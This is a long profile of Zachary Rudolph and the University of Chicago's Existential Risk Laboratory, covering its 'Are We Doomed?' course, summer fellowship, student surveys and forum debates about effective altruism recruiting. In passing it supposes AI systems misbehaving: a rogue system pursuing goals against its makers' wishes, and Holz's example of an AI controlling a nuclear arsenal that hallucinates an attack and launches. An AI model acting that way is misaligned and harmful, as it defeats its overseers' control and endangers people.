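# Zachary Rudolph and the University of Chicago's student research program on existential risk

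## Rudolph, the Existential Risk Laboratory and its course "Are We Doomed?"

Zachary (Zack) Rudolph is executive director of the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago. XLab teaches students about threats to civilization, mainly nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence, and pays some of them to spend a summer researching how to reduce those threats. The astrophysicist Daniel Holz is its founding director, according to *Daniel Holz*, his University of Chicago faculty biography. Most of XLab's work is field-building, which means bringing people, money and institutions into a research field rather than doing the research.

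An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity would recover. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Holz took "doom" to mean the end of civilization, in which some people might survive but without electricity, cell phones or functioning governments. Such a collapse would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if it were permanent. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant school in the field defines existential risk as the loss of a very large quantity of value, and that this definition brings in utilitarian and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. (Longtermism is the view that the interests of far-future generations should weigh heavily in present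 decisions.) The dispute matters little when the subject is a full nuclear war, but it matters more for Rudolph, whose early public writing belongs to the tradition that Cremer and Kemp criticize.

Little information about Rudolph's career is public, and none of it covers when he started at XLab, his degrees or his earlier jobs. It comes mostly from undated comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion board for a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Posting as ZacharyRudolph, he described about a year of undergraduate-level research on population axiologies, theories that rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. He had concluded that "something like a critical level utilitarian view" was close enough to correct. On that view, the value of a population is the sum of (*w* − *c*) over everyone in it, where *w* is a person's lifetime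 welfare and *c* is a fixed positive threshold. Setting *c* at zero gives total utilitarianism, on which a vast enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, flourishing one. A positive *c* avoids that result, but it also means that some lives worth living lower the population's value.

Rudolph was unsure at the time whether to pursue a career in philosophy, and asked how to go into research on "moral weighting", which he thought could close the gap between such theories and their use. In another, more practical early post, he proposed that donors fund a private organization to carry out "posterity impact assessments", which would judge policies by their effects on future people. Nobody had settled what should trigger an assessment or how far ahead it should look, and he reasoned that a private body could work this out and then give a government institute a finished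 method.

In other comments, Rudolph mentions having led a student group and having run the university's existential-risk fellowship one summer. In a later comment, he introduces himself as "Zack from XLab". He also posted the calls for applications to the 2023 and 2024 fellowships. None of this is a statement of the laboratory's purpose. Holz is the fullest public source on that.

### How the laboratory began

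Holz came to the subject through the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Chicago scientists from the Manhattan Project founded in 1945. The Bulletin sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself, and Holz chairs the board of experts that decides the time. Its offices are in the university's public policy school, but the Bulletin is not a research unit and has no formal connection with the university. So, he told Shapira, when students came to him wanting to learn about these threats and do something about them, "I have nothing to offer them."

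The course preceded the laboratory. Holz told Rivka Galchen, who wrote about the class for the New Yorker, that he conceived it after a run of discoveries about black holes and gravitational waves left him in "a postpartum depression of sorts" and wanting to do something that felt relevant. He planned the course with James Evans, a sociologist who directs the university's Knowledge Lab, before COVID-19 appeared, and they then had to hurry to add material on the pandemic. The first syllabus, Holz and Evans's *Are We Doomed?* (2021), lists Thursday meetings on Zoom starting April 1, 2021. More than 75 undergraduates enrolled, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Are we doomed?*, which dates from 2023, based on its reference to that year's Clock setting.

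After that the accounts are hard to reconcile. The magazine called the course a "proving ground" for XLab, which in 2023 was "still in the planning stages". But the summer program that would later carry XLab's name already existed. UChicago EA, the university's effective altruism group, had advertised it in *The Chicago School of Existential Risk (CSXR)* as a full-time research program for students concerned about AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, supported it under the same name. Good Ventures' grant record *University of Chicago* (2023) dates Open Philanthropy's first support to June 2022. It also lists a second grant, made in May 2023, to the Existential Risk Laboratory, "formerly known as the Chicago School of Existential Risk", and describes the laboratory only as a summer research fellowship.

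A grant notice dated July 6, two months later, describes a larger XLab. *The University of Chicago* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, reports $380,000 for a laboratory with a postdoctoral fellowship and undergraduate courses as well as the summer fellowship. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) is the latest account and the vaguest. It puts XLab's founding "a few years" after 2012, which is difficult to reconcile with a laboratory still in planning in 2023, and dates the summer program to 2022.

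A planned academic center and an existing student fellowship probably came together under one name in the first half of 2023. Holz founded the center. None of the notices about the Chicago School names the person who started it, and neither Holz's title nor Rudolph's remark about running a summer fellowship shows who did. The two halves also had different origins. The course came out of the Bulletin and its long concern with nuclear weapons, whereas Open Philanthropy made its 2023 grant from a program for "growing and empowering the EA community". By early 2024, Rudolph was announcing the fellowship and assisting in the course.

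### The course in Winter 2024

Holz and Evans taught "Are We Doomed?" for the second time in Winter 2024, this time in a classroom. Their syllabus, *Are We Doomed?* (2024), lists Rudolph as one of three teaching assistants. The class met on Thursdays from 2:00 to 4:50 for nine weeks, with a different guest each time.

| Date | Session | Guest | Among the assigned materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 4 | Nuclear annihilation | Rachel Bronson, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | The 2023 Doomsday Clock statement |
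| January 11 | Revolt of the machines | Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" |
| January 18 | Uncertainty and apocalypse | David Wallace-Wells, journalist | Chapters of *The Uninhabitable Earth* |
| January 25 | Environmental devastation | David Archer, climate scientist | The 2023 synthesis report of the UN climate panel |
| February 1 | Misinformation and conflict | Carl Bergstrom, biologist | A chapter of *Calling Bullshit* |
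| February 8 | Utopia and dystopia | Jacqueline Feke, philosopher | E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*; Plato's *Republic* |
| February 15 | Policy responses | Jerry Brown, former governor of California | Chapters of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* |
| February 22 | Pandemics | Asha George, biodefense specialist | The film *Contagion* |
| February 29 | The future of existential threats | Martin Rees, astronomer | Opening chapters of *The Era of Global Risk* |

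Each meeting included the guest's lecture, questions and at least an hour of discussion. Most weeks also had lists of films and novels. In a university release that Newswise carried during the course's first run, Holz said that he and Evans had not meant to make art so central. He said they found that it gave students from many majors a common language, and that films and novels "envision the future and our possible paths".

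The AI session covered superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the alignment problem, which is how to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Hinton, who helped develop modern machine learning and left Google in 2023, spoke by video. According to Galchen, the students had read beforehand about how AI could make synthetic bioweapons easier to engineer and put surveillance power into few hands, and how a rogue system might pursue its goals regardless of what its makers wanted. When asked how well safeguards would work, Hinton replied, "My advice is to be seventy-six." He recommended plumbing to a student who wondered which careers AI would eliminate, saying that human bodies might keep their advantage longer than human intelligence would.

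Holz said in the 2021 release that he and Evans had not come in with an agenda, and some weeks of the later syllabus support this. One session paired Wallace-Wells's warnings about the climate with his more hopeful "Beyond Catastrophe" and the introduction to Hannah Ritchie's *Not the End of the World*. The AI week was more one-sided, and a student could finish it knowing little about why some researchers are not alarmed. Hinton co-wrote the first required reading, the second was a list of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, and the third, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that experts who dismiss the danger of superintelligent AI are wrong. The optional list included an hour-long video on how language models work, but nothing by a skeptic.

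### How students took it

Holz told the university magazine that one of the big challenges was "to inform people without leaving them despondent". After the 2024 course, he told UChicago News that dwelling on the darkness "doesn't lead to action".

The magazine inferred from the final projects of 2021 that many students had left the course hopeful, though graded projects are a poor measure of mood. Holz and Evans had asked for "one modest object that belongs to this future world", and one student submitted a recipe for clean water. But the class also produced plans for doomsday bunkers and a version of the children's book *Goodnight Moon* "adapted for Doom", which suggest gallows humor at least as much as hope.

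Testimony from 2024 is more direct but scarce. The New Yorker's podcast *What Do We Know About How the World Might End?* (2024) describes Galchen as having observed the course and its students for a semester. In the opening scene of her article, the students laugh at Hinton's jokes about dying before the end. Audrey Scott, a fourth-year student of astrophysics and anthropology, told UChicago News that "grief is the wrong emotion". She saw some use in anger and bargaining but thought people should never reach acceptance, because that would mean giving up. Seeing others take the questions seriously made her feel less alone. For their project, she and some classmates built a board game in which players survive a series of disasters on the way to becoming a spacefaring civilization. Scott was speaking to the university's own news service, and one articulate volunteer cannot represent several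 dozen students. Still, her account suggests that the course had stirred her to act, as Holz intended.

### One laboratory for many risks

Most research centers in this area study a single threat, such as nuclear war or climate change. Holz argues for studying several together because they rarely occur alone. He told Physics Today that worry about AI is generally worry about "AI plus something else", such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons or in cyberattacks. He worked through the nuclear example with Shapira. In it, an AI system that controls a nuclear arsenal hallucinates an attack and launches. The result could be called a nuclear catastrophe or an AI catastrophe, and a specialist in only one of those fields would have missed half of the cause. In his account, climate change also does its worst damage indirectly, by displacing people and setting states against each other over water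 and farmland.

Holz has been trying to put this into a "doomsday equation", and has found that even mild couplings between the risks greatly change the total. In an invented example, the chance of nuclear war over some period is 10 percent in a calm world and 30 percent in a world of climate-driven conflict, and the chance of such conflict is 40 percent. The overall chance of nuclear war is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30, or 18 percent, so an analyst who assumed a calm world would underestimate it by nearly half. The result depends on the size of the coupling, and Holz said he was only starting work on the equation. The Clock's board still reaches its figure by discussion and consensus.

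Shapira's doubts were about the relative size of the threats. He put the chance that climate change would directly kill half of humanity by 2050 at about 1 percent, against 20 percent for nuclear war, and he placed AI in a category of its own. Holz agreed that climate change would probably cause fewer direct deaths in the coming decades, but argued that it matters because of its effect on the other risks. This gives a nuclear specialist good reason to learn about AI and the climate, but it doesn't settle how a course or a laboratory should divide its time. If Shapira is right about AI, giving it one week in nine is too little. Holz's second reason for covering several threats is that XLab's students want to be broadly informed and find it unsatisfying to be told to pick one.

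AI's share of the teaching has since grown. Holz expected the next version of "Are We Doomed?" to assign *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. XLab also offers an online primer in AI safety for students who want to contribute to research. A student group runs its own program on AI safety and AI governance (the laws, institutions and agreements that steer AI development). "Are We Doomed?" was the only undergraduate class that Physics Today listed in June 2026.

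XLab's academic ambitions go well beyond that. In the 2023 grant notice, the goal was a minor in Existential Risk Studies, within an entity that had active faculty research groups. By early 2026 Holz was speaking of "potentially a minor or a major", and in June he spoke of a degree program, with the ultimate goal of creating "a new discipline that holistically addresses existential threats". He gave no dates for any of these. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Rees co-founded in 2012, is further along. It opened a one-year master's program in 2025 with about 30 students from 14 countries, and plans to admit its first doctoral students in 2027. At Chicago, students who want to go beyond the one class can join research projects during the year or apply for the Summer Research Fellowship, in which each fellow works on a project with a mentor.

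## The first summer cohort in 2022 and Rudolph's views on training students

The summer program first ran in 2022, as the Chicago School of Existential Risk. Its advertisement offered undergraduate and graduate students twelve weeks of full-time, in-person research on AI and biosecurity, which was also meant to inform government policy. The advertisement is undated, so the twelve weeks may have been the plan for the second summer rather than the length of the first.

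In a forum comment, Rudolph wrote that he "ran the UChicago x-risk [existential risk] fellowship this summer". The comment is undated but appears between others he wrote in August and November 2022. He and his colleagues had advertised only to University of Chicago students. About two thirds of the fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk, though he did not say how many fellows there were.

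### What the first fellows reported

Rudolph surveyed the fellows and briefly summarized the results. Among those who had not known about existential risk beforehand, he reported "a dramatic increase" in how important they thought the work was and how familiar they said they were with it. Many also wrote that they intended to work on related topics, which they had not written when asked the same question earlier.

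Asking the same question twice is better than asking only at the end, when people may misremember where they started. But Rudolph published no figures, so readers can't check whether "dramatic" is accurate. Familiarity was bound to rise over a summer of full-time work on the subject. The fellows gave their other answers to the people who ran their program, and some may have wanted to please them. He also described no comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place, some of whom might have become more concerned about AI anyway. Fellows who intended to pursue a career in the field at the end of the summer may not have done so, and no systematic follow-up of the 2022 cohort is public.

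Three larger programs, at Stanford, at Cambridge and in Switzerland, gave their fellows a joint survey that year. Rudolph heard about it after his own program had started, and kept his original form. The joint survey showed much less change than his. On average, fellows estimated about a 0.8 chance of spending at least five years in work closely related to reducing existential risk, both at the start and at the end. Their comfort with taking on a large research project hardly changed either, although they named learning to do research as one of the most valuable parts of the summer. Fifty people completed the final form, but the organizers could match only 25 of them to their answers from the start.

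Nandini Shiralkar, an organizer of the Cambridge program, replied that Rudolph's finding was "very promising" and suggested why it differed. Cambridge had received over 650 applications for about 24 places, so it might have selected more heavily for people who were already engaged. A fellow who starts at 0.8, for example, cannot rise far. Shiralkar thought that the programs' events, projects and aims might also have mattered, and wanted to coordinate surveys if Chicago ran its fellowship again.

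The Swiss program supports the explanation from selection. It had about 80 applicants for 21 places and deliberately chose some who knew little about the field. Its fellows arrived less committed and changed their minds more. However, the changes went in both directions, and four fellows left with much lower estimates than they arrived with. Rudolph mentioned only increases. He may have seen no decreases or left them out of a short comment.

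A decrease is not necessarily a failure. In an undated comment that predates the fellowship, Rudolph told someone choosing a career for its impact that they did not seem to be "putting much of a weight on what you want to do". In another, he suggested shadowing, interning with or talking to people in the jobs under consideration, to learn what the work was like day to day. By that standard, a fellow who discovers over a summer that research is a poor fit has learned something useful, even though this would count as a loss in a survey that measures success by rising commitment.

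### Whether to pay student organizers

In early August 2022, Rudolph asked Open Philanthropy a set of questions about paying the students who run campus groups. Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, who worked there, had announced two fellowships and invited questions. The University Group Organizer Fellowship would pay students at any university to run groups on effective altruism, AI safety, forecasting and similar subjects. The Century Fellowship would give a few people early in their careers more than $100,000 a year for two years.

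Rudolph asked his questions imagining that he still led a student group. He doubted that most undergraduates could put in 40 hours a week, and thought the announcement said too little about part-time work. He worried more about who would apply. Groups often hand leadership to rising second-years, and an 18- or 19-year-old who has just taken over may think it presumptuous to ask for money, "if not somehow wrong to be paid for an altruistic effort". He thought this was especially true of the students who could do the most extra work if they were paid. He suggested that the funder describe a good applicant or let other people refer candidates. He also asked what one of three leaders should do if the other two were not applying.

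Bergal answered that most grants so far were for 15 hours a week or less, and promised to make this clearer. She wrote that anyone who spent more than five hours a semester on organizing should strongly consider applying, even if they would have done the work unpaid, because people generally do better work when paid and because pay shows others that the work is valued. All the leaders of a group could apply. There was no referral system, though she and her colleagues considered references.

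That deals with most of Rudolph's questions but only partly with his main one. A scheme that relies on students to put themselves forward will tend to miss those who are embarrassed to, and an invitation to apply helps only if they read and believe it. Minh Nguyen, a student in Singapore who had organized groups for years, saw a different problem. In Nguyen's experience, good organizers expect to work unpaid, then leave for the first part-time job that comes along because everyone around them ranks career progress above social impact.

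Zabel's case for paying organizers rested on a survey of people doing the work that Open Philanthropy valued most. Respondents divided credit for putting them on their current path among sources connected with the effective altruism movement. The movement's groups received 6 to 7 percent of that credit, and two thirds to three quarters of the groups' share, or roughly 4 to 5 percent of the total, went to student groups. The share is small, but student groups are also cheap. She thought that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a very strong group, rather than a middling one, by five percentage points. She had no evidence yet that it would, and called the scheme an experiment. She also worried that higher pay would look frivolous and would attract people who didn't share the funder's goals to a job whose results are hard to measure.

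When Bergal and Zabel wrote, Open Philanthropy had offered money to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly. By April 2024 the scheme's total had reached about $5.9 million. Rudolph is not known to have written about organizer pay again.

### Trying out institutions in private

Also in 2022, Rudolph entered a proposal for private "posterity impact assessments" in a contest run by the Future Fund, part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable offshoot of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Beckstead (2022), in *The Future Fund’s Project Ideas Competition*, offered $5,000 for each idea that the fund liked enough to put on its website. The contest opened on February 27 and had drawn close to 1,000 submissions by March 24, when Beckstead announced the winners. Rudolph presumably entered between those dates.

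The second half of the entry, *Funding private versions of Longtermist Political Institutions*, suggested that donors could also pay for a trial "Futures Assembly", in which a representative sample of a country's population would deliberate over how much policymakers should consider the interests of future people. Rudolph expected the trial to set a precedent for government versions and to provide "a democratically legitimate advocate for longtermist policy decisions" without the need to pass a law first.

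This is harder to defend than the case for the impact assessments, where the aim is to work out a method. An assembly that is free to deliberate may conclude that policymakers already do enough for future people, and then it would not advocate for longtermism. But if its sponsors choose the question, briefing materials and experts to get the opposite result, it loses the legitimacy that was the reason for holding it. *Institutions for Future Generations*, a survey of such designs on the same forum, includes among its tests an institution's long-run effectiveness, its political feasibility and the likelihood that other interests will co-opt it. Rudolph's proposal does well on feasibility, but a privately funded assembly is obviously vulnerable to co-option by its funder.

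His argument from precedent can also support the opposite conclusion. In an undated comment on a different subject, funding for policy work, Bergal worried about projects "taking up the space", so that later, better ones have to work through them. A clumsy first assembly could create the same problem for a good second one. No later statement by Rudolph on either institution is known.

### The case for broad groups

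FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and organizations that depended on the FTX Future Fund lost that funding. In a comment probably from that month, Rudolph urged Open Philanthropy to evaluate these organizations quickly and give emergency funding to the most promising. He argued that staff who left would be hard to replace, and that an organization that suddenly dropped its projects would make the next organization in its field less credible. He compared the idea to topping up wages during the pandemic, as some countries had done while the United States relied on unemployment insurance. He said he had not received Future Fund money or worked for an organization that had.

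David Manheim drew a more radical lesson. On November 18, in *EA is a global community*, Manheim (2022) argued that the movement should stop trying to be one. People had trusted Bankman-Fried partly because everyone else seemed to. Manheim thought a small community can afford to trust its members by default, but a large one needs checks and hierarchy and eventually becomes "in effect, a church". He preferred separate professional and local groups that funded themselves. He wanted to end campus recruitment, which he called "always somewhat creepy". Students could still recommend books to friends or host reading groups, but the aim would be to get people to consider ideas, and no central funder would subsidize it. He accepted that funders would then find it harder to spot promising young people, and thought that was good. He wanted people to show that they could achieve something before anyone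 flew them to conferences.

Rudolph replied the same day that he "pretty strongly" disagreed. The effective altruism he knew was a loose coalition, without unaccountable leaders setting its agenda. He conceded that he disliked some things about it, including an expensive, opaque book tour by the philosopher William MacAskill and people who treated its conferences as a chance to hang out. But he thought Manheim's changes would mostly hinder work on the problems themselves.

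He argued that a university may have too few students interested in any one cause to sustain a club for it, but enough for a single club that covers several, which would also need fewer organizers than five separate clubs. Without such clubs, he wrote, the movement would mostly "cede ground and attention to things like consulting, finance, and tech firms". He saw "enormous" value in senior people giving substantial help to projects that aren't theirs because they recognize a shared motive. He feared that organizations without a common community would cooperate less and compete more for resources. He also argued that people in a community with no fixed cause can change priorities when the evidence changes, as he said the movement had done several times since he joined. He thought anyone who wanted to end community building ought to show that it didn't work, and that one failure, however harmful,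 was not enough to show this.

He noted that he had written this fairly quickly. It remains his fullest public statement on student groups, and as of November 2026 he had posted nothing that revised it. His few later comments, including a note to a rejected applicant, are short and about other matters.

### Objections to it

The point about critical mass was already in doubt at Open Philanthropy. Three months earlier, Zabel had written that if she and her colleagues were seeing the evidence about AI for the first time, they would probably not recruit through effective altruism at all. She argued that most people already think human extinction would be terrible and need "no fancy philosophy" to want to prevent it. She expected groups focused only on AI safety to attract people whom the philosophy put off, and she has largely been proved right. The Anchorage Daily News carried a report in July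 2023 that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half, and that about 100 students had completed the Stanford group's discussion courses. These are wealthy universities, and Open Philanthropy paid many of the organizers, so a broad club may still be the only practical one at a small college. Broad clubs may also produce the organizers of single-cause groups. Gabriel Mukobi, who helped organize the Stanford group, is an example of Rudolph's point about changing priorities. He had cared most about animal welfare before he came to AI through the university's effective altruism club.

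Ryan Carey replied to Manheim a day after Rudolph did. He thought that people in the movement had treated being "value-aligned" as a shorthand for being trustworthy, and that Bankman-Fried had met the standard for value alignment without being trustworthy. This is a serious problem for Rudolph's argument, because a senior person who is generous to strangers after quickly recognizing shared motives is also easier for a dishonest stranger to deceive. Carey favored something closer to a professional network. Even if movements attract more talent, he doubted that they attract the right talent.

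Another commenter, posting as aogara, said the community had kept him engaged through three years in an unrelated job. Later a university organizer invited him to a reading group, and within months he had quit a startup job to work on AI safety. This is the kind of story Rudolph had in mind, and in this case a technology company lost the employee. But aogara also admitted that he used to defer too much to others about which causes mattered. If many members do the same, the community changes its priorities when its most respected people change theirs, which is less reassuring than if it changed them in response to evidence.

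The journalist Matthew Yglesias thought that effective altruists had stopped applying their own standards. He said they used to mock charities for holding galas, but came to see "a fellowship slash vacation in the Bahamas" as virtuous once they counted their community as a good in itself. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that the movement had always judged spending by what it achieved, not how it looked. That is right in principle, and it means that those who spend the money must show what it achieved. Zabel's survey was a start, but her full estimates of cost-effectiveness were confidential. Rudolph offered no numbers, and his own fellowship's survey cannot provide them.

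In a later reply, Manheim said his biggest concern was college groups run by "well-intentioned 21 year olds with very limited life experience", often with little outside supervision. Rudolph described a similar situation, in which a nervous second-year inherits a club, but he used it to argue for support.

The 2023 news report put Open Philanthropy's spending on a pipeline of people to fight rogue AI at nearly half a billion dollars, and said that undergraduate leaders could receive as much as $80,000 a year, plus health insurance and group expenses. If that was the full-time rate, a student working 15 hours of a 40-hour week would get about $30,000, which is still a lot for running a club. Rudolph had questioned the same ambiguity about full-time pay a year earlier. The report also included criticism from outside the movement by Timnit Gebru, formerly co-lead of Google's ethical AI team,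 who said that talk of extinction had "hijacked" attention from present harms such as racist algorithms. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that those harms deserved a robust response too, and that the foundation had funded work on the speculative risks because few others did. The clubs helped members find jobs at AI startups as well as at nonprofits, which complicates Rudolph's picture of competing with technology firms for graduates.

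Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford class on human extinction, complained that authors in the field posted drafts on forums and revised them in response to comments, so that "the academic world is being cut out". A university fellowship with mentors is better placed to avoid this than a student club, provided that some of the mentors disagree with the premise.

In ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown*, broadcast in September 2026, Hank Hoffmann, who chairs the University of Chicago's computer science department, said he did not think "AI by itself poses a threat to humanity". Dan Linna, who directs law and technology initiatives at Northwestern University, said most experts would say a truly threatening general intelligence is many breakthroughs away. Linna cited no survey of experts, and neither man was discussing XLab. Hoffmann was less dismissive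 of the risks than the headline suggests. He saw benefits in a slowdown because AI was producing software faster than people could verify it, and he feared attacks on power grids and financial networks. These concerns are close to Holz's worry about AI in combination with something else.

In the 2022 survey, newcomers came to see the work as more important, which Rudolph presented as good news. That is good news only if the work is as important as they came to believe, and it may not be if Hoffmann and Linna are right about extinction. The survey measured how much the fellows' views had changed, but it could not show whether they had learned something true or had been influenced by a summer among people who already agreed.

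## The summer fellowship from 2023 to 2026

In spring 2023 XLab began to advertise the summer fellowship beyond the University of Chicago. Rudolph posted *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2023 Summer Research Fellowship* on the Effective Altruism Forum, inviting undergraduate and graduate students in any subject to apply. They needed no background in research or existential risk. The only conditions were the right to work in the United States and a willingness to spend the summer in Chicago.

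### From application to final paper

XLab described the program most fully in 2024. Applications that year were due by March 22, and the form took about two and a half hours. XLab invited promising applicants to a 30-minute interview and planned to announce decisions in the first week of April. The fellows started on June 10. They could live and eat on campus for free, and XLab expected them not to take a full course load or work long hours elsewhere unless doing so was directly relevant to their project.

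Fellows could arrive without a research question, and staff met them one to one to help them find and narrow a project. The call listed ten existing studies as examples of suitable work. Four concerned nuclear weapons, including one on upgrades to Russia's submarine fleet and another on seaweed as a food source after a nuclear war. Three were about AI, and two were about DNA screening and pathogen tracking. The tenth was a RAND Corporation study of whether AI would help someone plan a large biological attack.

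Each project, whether by one fellow or a team, also had a mentor who knew the subject. In 2023 the mentors were faculty members or existential risk researchers. The fellows came together for workshops on research skills, talks with guest speakers, dinners and peer review sessions.

Over the summer, a beginner might write a literature review, while a more experienced fellow might write a white paper, a policy report or a full research paper. Some fellows could then stay on as affiliate researchers.

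### The change in 2026

These terms hardly changed for three summers. *Call for Applications* (JoNeedsSleep, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, announced the 2025 fellowship in much the same words as the year before, and the fellowship was still open to students of all experience levels. XLab then rewrote the terms for 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 12 – August 18 | June 10 – August 16 | June 16 – August 22 | June 15 – August 22 |
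| Stipend and housing | $7,000 with housing and meals, or $9,600 without | $7,500, with optional free housing and meals | $7,500 with housing and meals, or $9,500 without | $10,000 with housing and meals; technical fellows also get $4,000 for computing |
| Planned places | 10–20, at least half for AI projects | Not stated | 10–20 | 15–20 |
| Subjects | AI safety and governance, biosecurity, extreme climate change, nuclear safety | AI, pathogens, nuclear weapons, and "risk multipliers" such as climate-induced migration | As in 2024 | AI safety and security, nuclear security, or the two together |
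| Eligibility | Students of any subject and experience level with US work authorization | As in 2023 | Students in the United States, of any subject and experience level | Students and early-career researchers with US work authorization, a commitment to the field and knowledge of it |
| Time to apply | Up to 1.5 hours | About 2.5 hours | Up to 3 hours | Up to 3 hours, or about half an hour with a proposal ready |
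| Expected output | A research project, form not stated | Literature review, white paper, policy report or full paper | A research project, form not stated | Journal article, workshop submission, white paper or equivalent |

In 2023 XLab presented the summer partly as a way to "trial a research position". By 2026 its ideal applicant had already shown commitment to a career in AI safety or nuclear security, knew the open questions and could work independently. XLab required no technical background in general, but it expected anyone with a technical project to have completed ARENA (a course in the programming and machine learning used in AI safety research) or something similar.

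Fellows also became more responsible for planning their projects. In 2023 the staff and the mentor promised to help each fellow find and shape a project. In 2026 fellows had to choose the question, justify its importance and pick the methods. They also had to identify and approach suitable mentors, with help from staff, while a research manager checked on their progress. *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)*, a listing for job-seekers in the effective altruism movement, also noted that technical fellows received $4,000 in credit for computing and access to commercial AI models. The credit helps students whose experiments require thousands of queries to a model, or a rented processor to retrain one.

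AI safety is a young field whose researchers have not agreed on what the basic problems are, so XLab thought they had probably overlooked important ones. It also thought the literature was shallow enough for a dedicated junior researcher to catch up with it within months. Hardly anyone knows both AI and nuclear weapons well. XLab thought nuclear specialists had paid too little attention to what follows a detonation, such as civil defense and nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause). It wanted fellows to find gaps like these themselves, as practice for running a research program. Research assistants get little of that practice because they work on someone else's question. This argument is XLab's, and Rudolph is not known to have made it under his own name.

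Part of the argument is persuasive. If catching up on the literature takes months, a complete beginner will spend most of a ten-week fellowship doing that. Someone who has already done the reading can start research in June and is more likely to finish with a paper that others can use.

But the claim about overlooked questions also supports admitting outsiders. People who have taken the same courses and read the same papers may well overlook the same questions. A student of epidemiology or military history might notice one of them, but would have had a better chance of a place in 2023 than in 2026. XLab's experience gives some support for admitting such students. In the 2024 call, it wrote that earlier fellows with little exposure to the topics or to research had been "extremely successful nonetheless", although it did not say what they had achieved. Even in 2026 it urged hesitant people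 to apply, saying that some of its strongest fellows had been very unsure whether they were ready.

### What the 2023 fellows valued

The 2024 call also included six anonymous testimonials from the 2023 cohort. The organizers chose them to attract applicants, so their warmth doesn't show how the average fellow felt, but what the fellows praised is more informative. Five of the six praised the company of the other fellows. None praised a mentor, though the organizers would presumably have been glad to advertise that too. One fellow had expected the program to be "more about just me and my mentor" and was pleased to find otherwise.

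The 2026 criteria would probably have excluded several of these fellows. One had known nobody interested in existential risk and found it valuable to meet people who had "spent so much time in the field". Another said that without "countless conversations" with the cohort, they would not have understood AI well enough to write their report. A third arrived with little confidence in their technical ability, "fully planning to just write a governance report", and left knowing they could start a research project and carry it out decently. Under the 2026 rules, that fellow would have been expected to complete a technical course before starting.

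The first two learned from fellows who knew more than they did. In a mixed cohort, then, the experienced fellows serve partly as unpaid teachers. Some of them may enjoy this, but it takes time from their own projects. When everyone arrives knowing the basics of the field, conversations can start at a higher level, but newcomers have to learn those basics elsewhere.

By 2026 they had more places to find it. XLab's online primer in AI safety and the campus student group's programs cost far less per person than ten weeks of housing, meals and a stipend, so it makes sense to give the fellowship places to people who can use them fully. However, the cheaper routes are a weaker test of whether someone likes research, because a student can't learn from a primer how they will cope with six weeks on a question that isn't working out. One 2023 fellow listed finding out whether they liked research as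 a main benefit of the fellowship, because individual research was more intensive and independent than anything they had done before.

The narrower choice of subjects also has a drawback, since biosecurity and climate change were no longer subjects in their own right in 2026, although a project on AI and engineered pathogens could presumably still count as AI safety. A 2023 fellow had been glad to learn about "unfamiliar areas like nuclear and biotech threats" from the other fellows. Holz's argument for studying several risks together would be a reason to keep that variety. The new program kept only the pairing of AI with nuclear weapons, which is his standard example.

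XLab's existing work may explain why nuclear weapons remained a fellowship topic. In mid-2026 the university advertised for someone to lead the laboratory's nuclear program, at $72,000 to $83,500 a year. According to the advertisement (*XLab Nuclear Program Lead*), the program had organized an assembly of Nobel laureates on preventing nuclear war, and 129 laureates signed its declaration. The new lead would help with the summer fellowship's work on nuclear risk and connect students with mentors.

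### Why XLab turned people away

In *On failing to get EA jobs*, an applicant using the pseudonym Ávila reported 18 rejections, most of them in the first round. XLab's was among them, and 12 of the 18 came from organizations connected with effective altruism. Ávila wrote the post before June 2024, so the XLab rejection was probably from that year's selection.

Rudolph replied in the comments and offered to send a few sentences of feedback by email. He also listed the most common reasons why XLab rejected people before an interview:

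- They gave no indication of US citizenship or a student visa.
- Their answers seemed to come from ChatGPT.
- Their answer to an exercise in the application did not show "clearly and compellingly" how it was relevant to reducing global catastrophic risk.
- It was unclear how far they shared the program's mission.

Ávila found this "even more puzzling". After rereading a saved copy of the application, Ávila believed it clearly met all of these criteria. Ávila also thought they were easy to judge, because most were about whether an applicant had done something, not how well. Ávila thanked Rudolph for offering feedback but wanted to stay anonymous, and the thread contains no explanation of the decision.

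Ávila is right about work authorization, which an applicant either has or lacks, but the other criteria are matters of judgment. A reader can mistake stiff prose for a chatbot's, and applicants are poor judges of whether their own answers are compelling. A simpler explanation is that an application can avoid all the common faults Rudolph listed and still lose to better ones for the 10 to 20 places. His list would help a careless applicant more than a good one who narrowly missed out.

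His last criterion was also hard to reconcile with the invitation. XLab told students of any experience level to apply, even if they doubted that their background fitted. A student who had only just heard of existential risk could reasonably have thought this included them, then struggled to show a commitment they had not yet formed. Rudolph may have wanted only a sincere interest in reducing the risks, which a newcomer can have. In its call, XLab mentioned work that could reduce catastrophic risk but did not explain how it would judge an applicant's motives.

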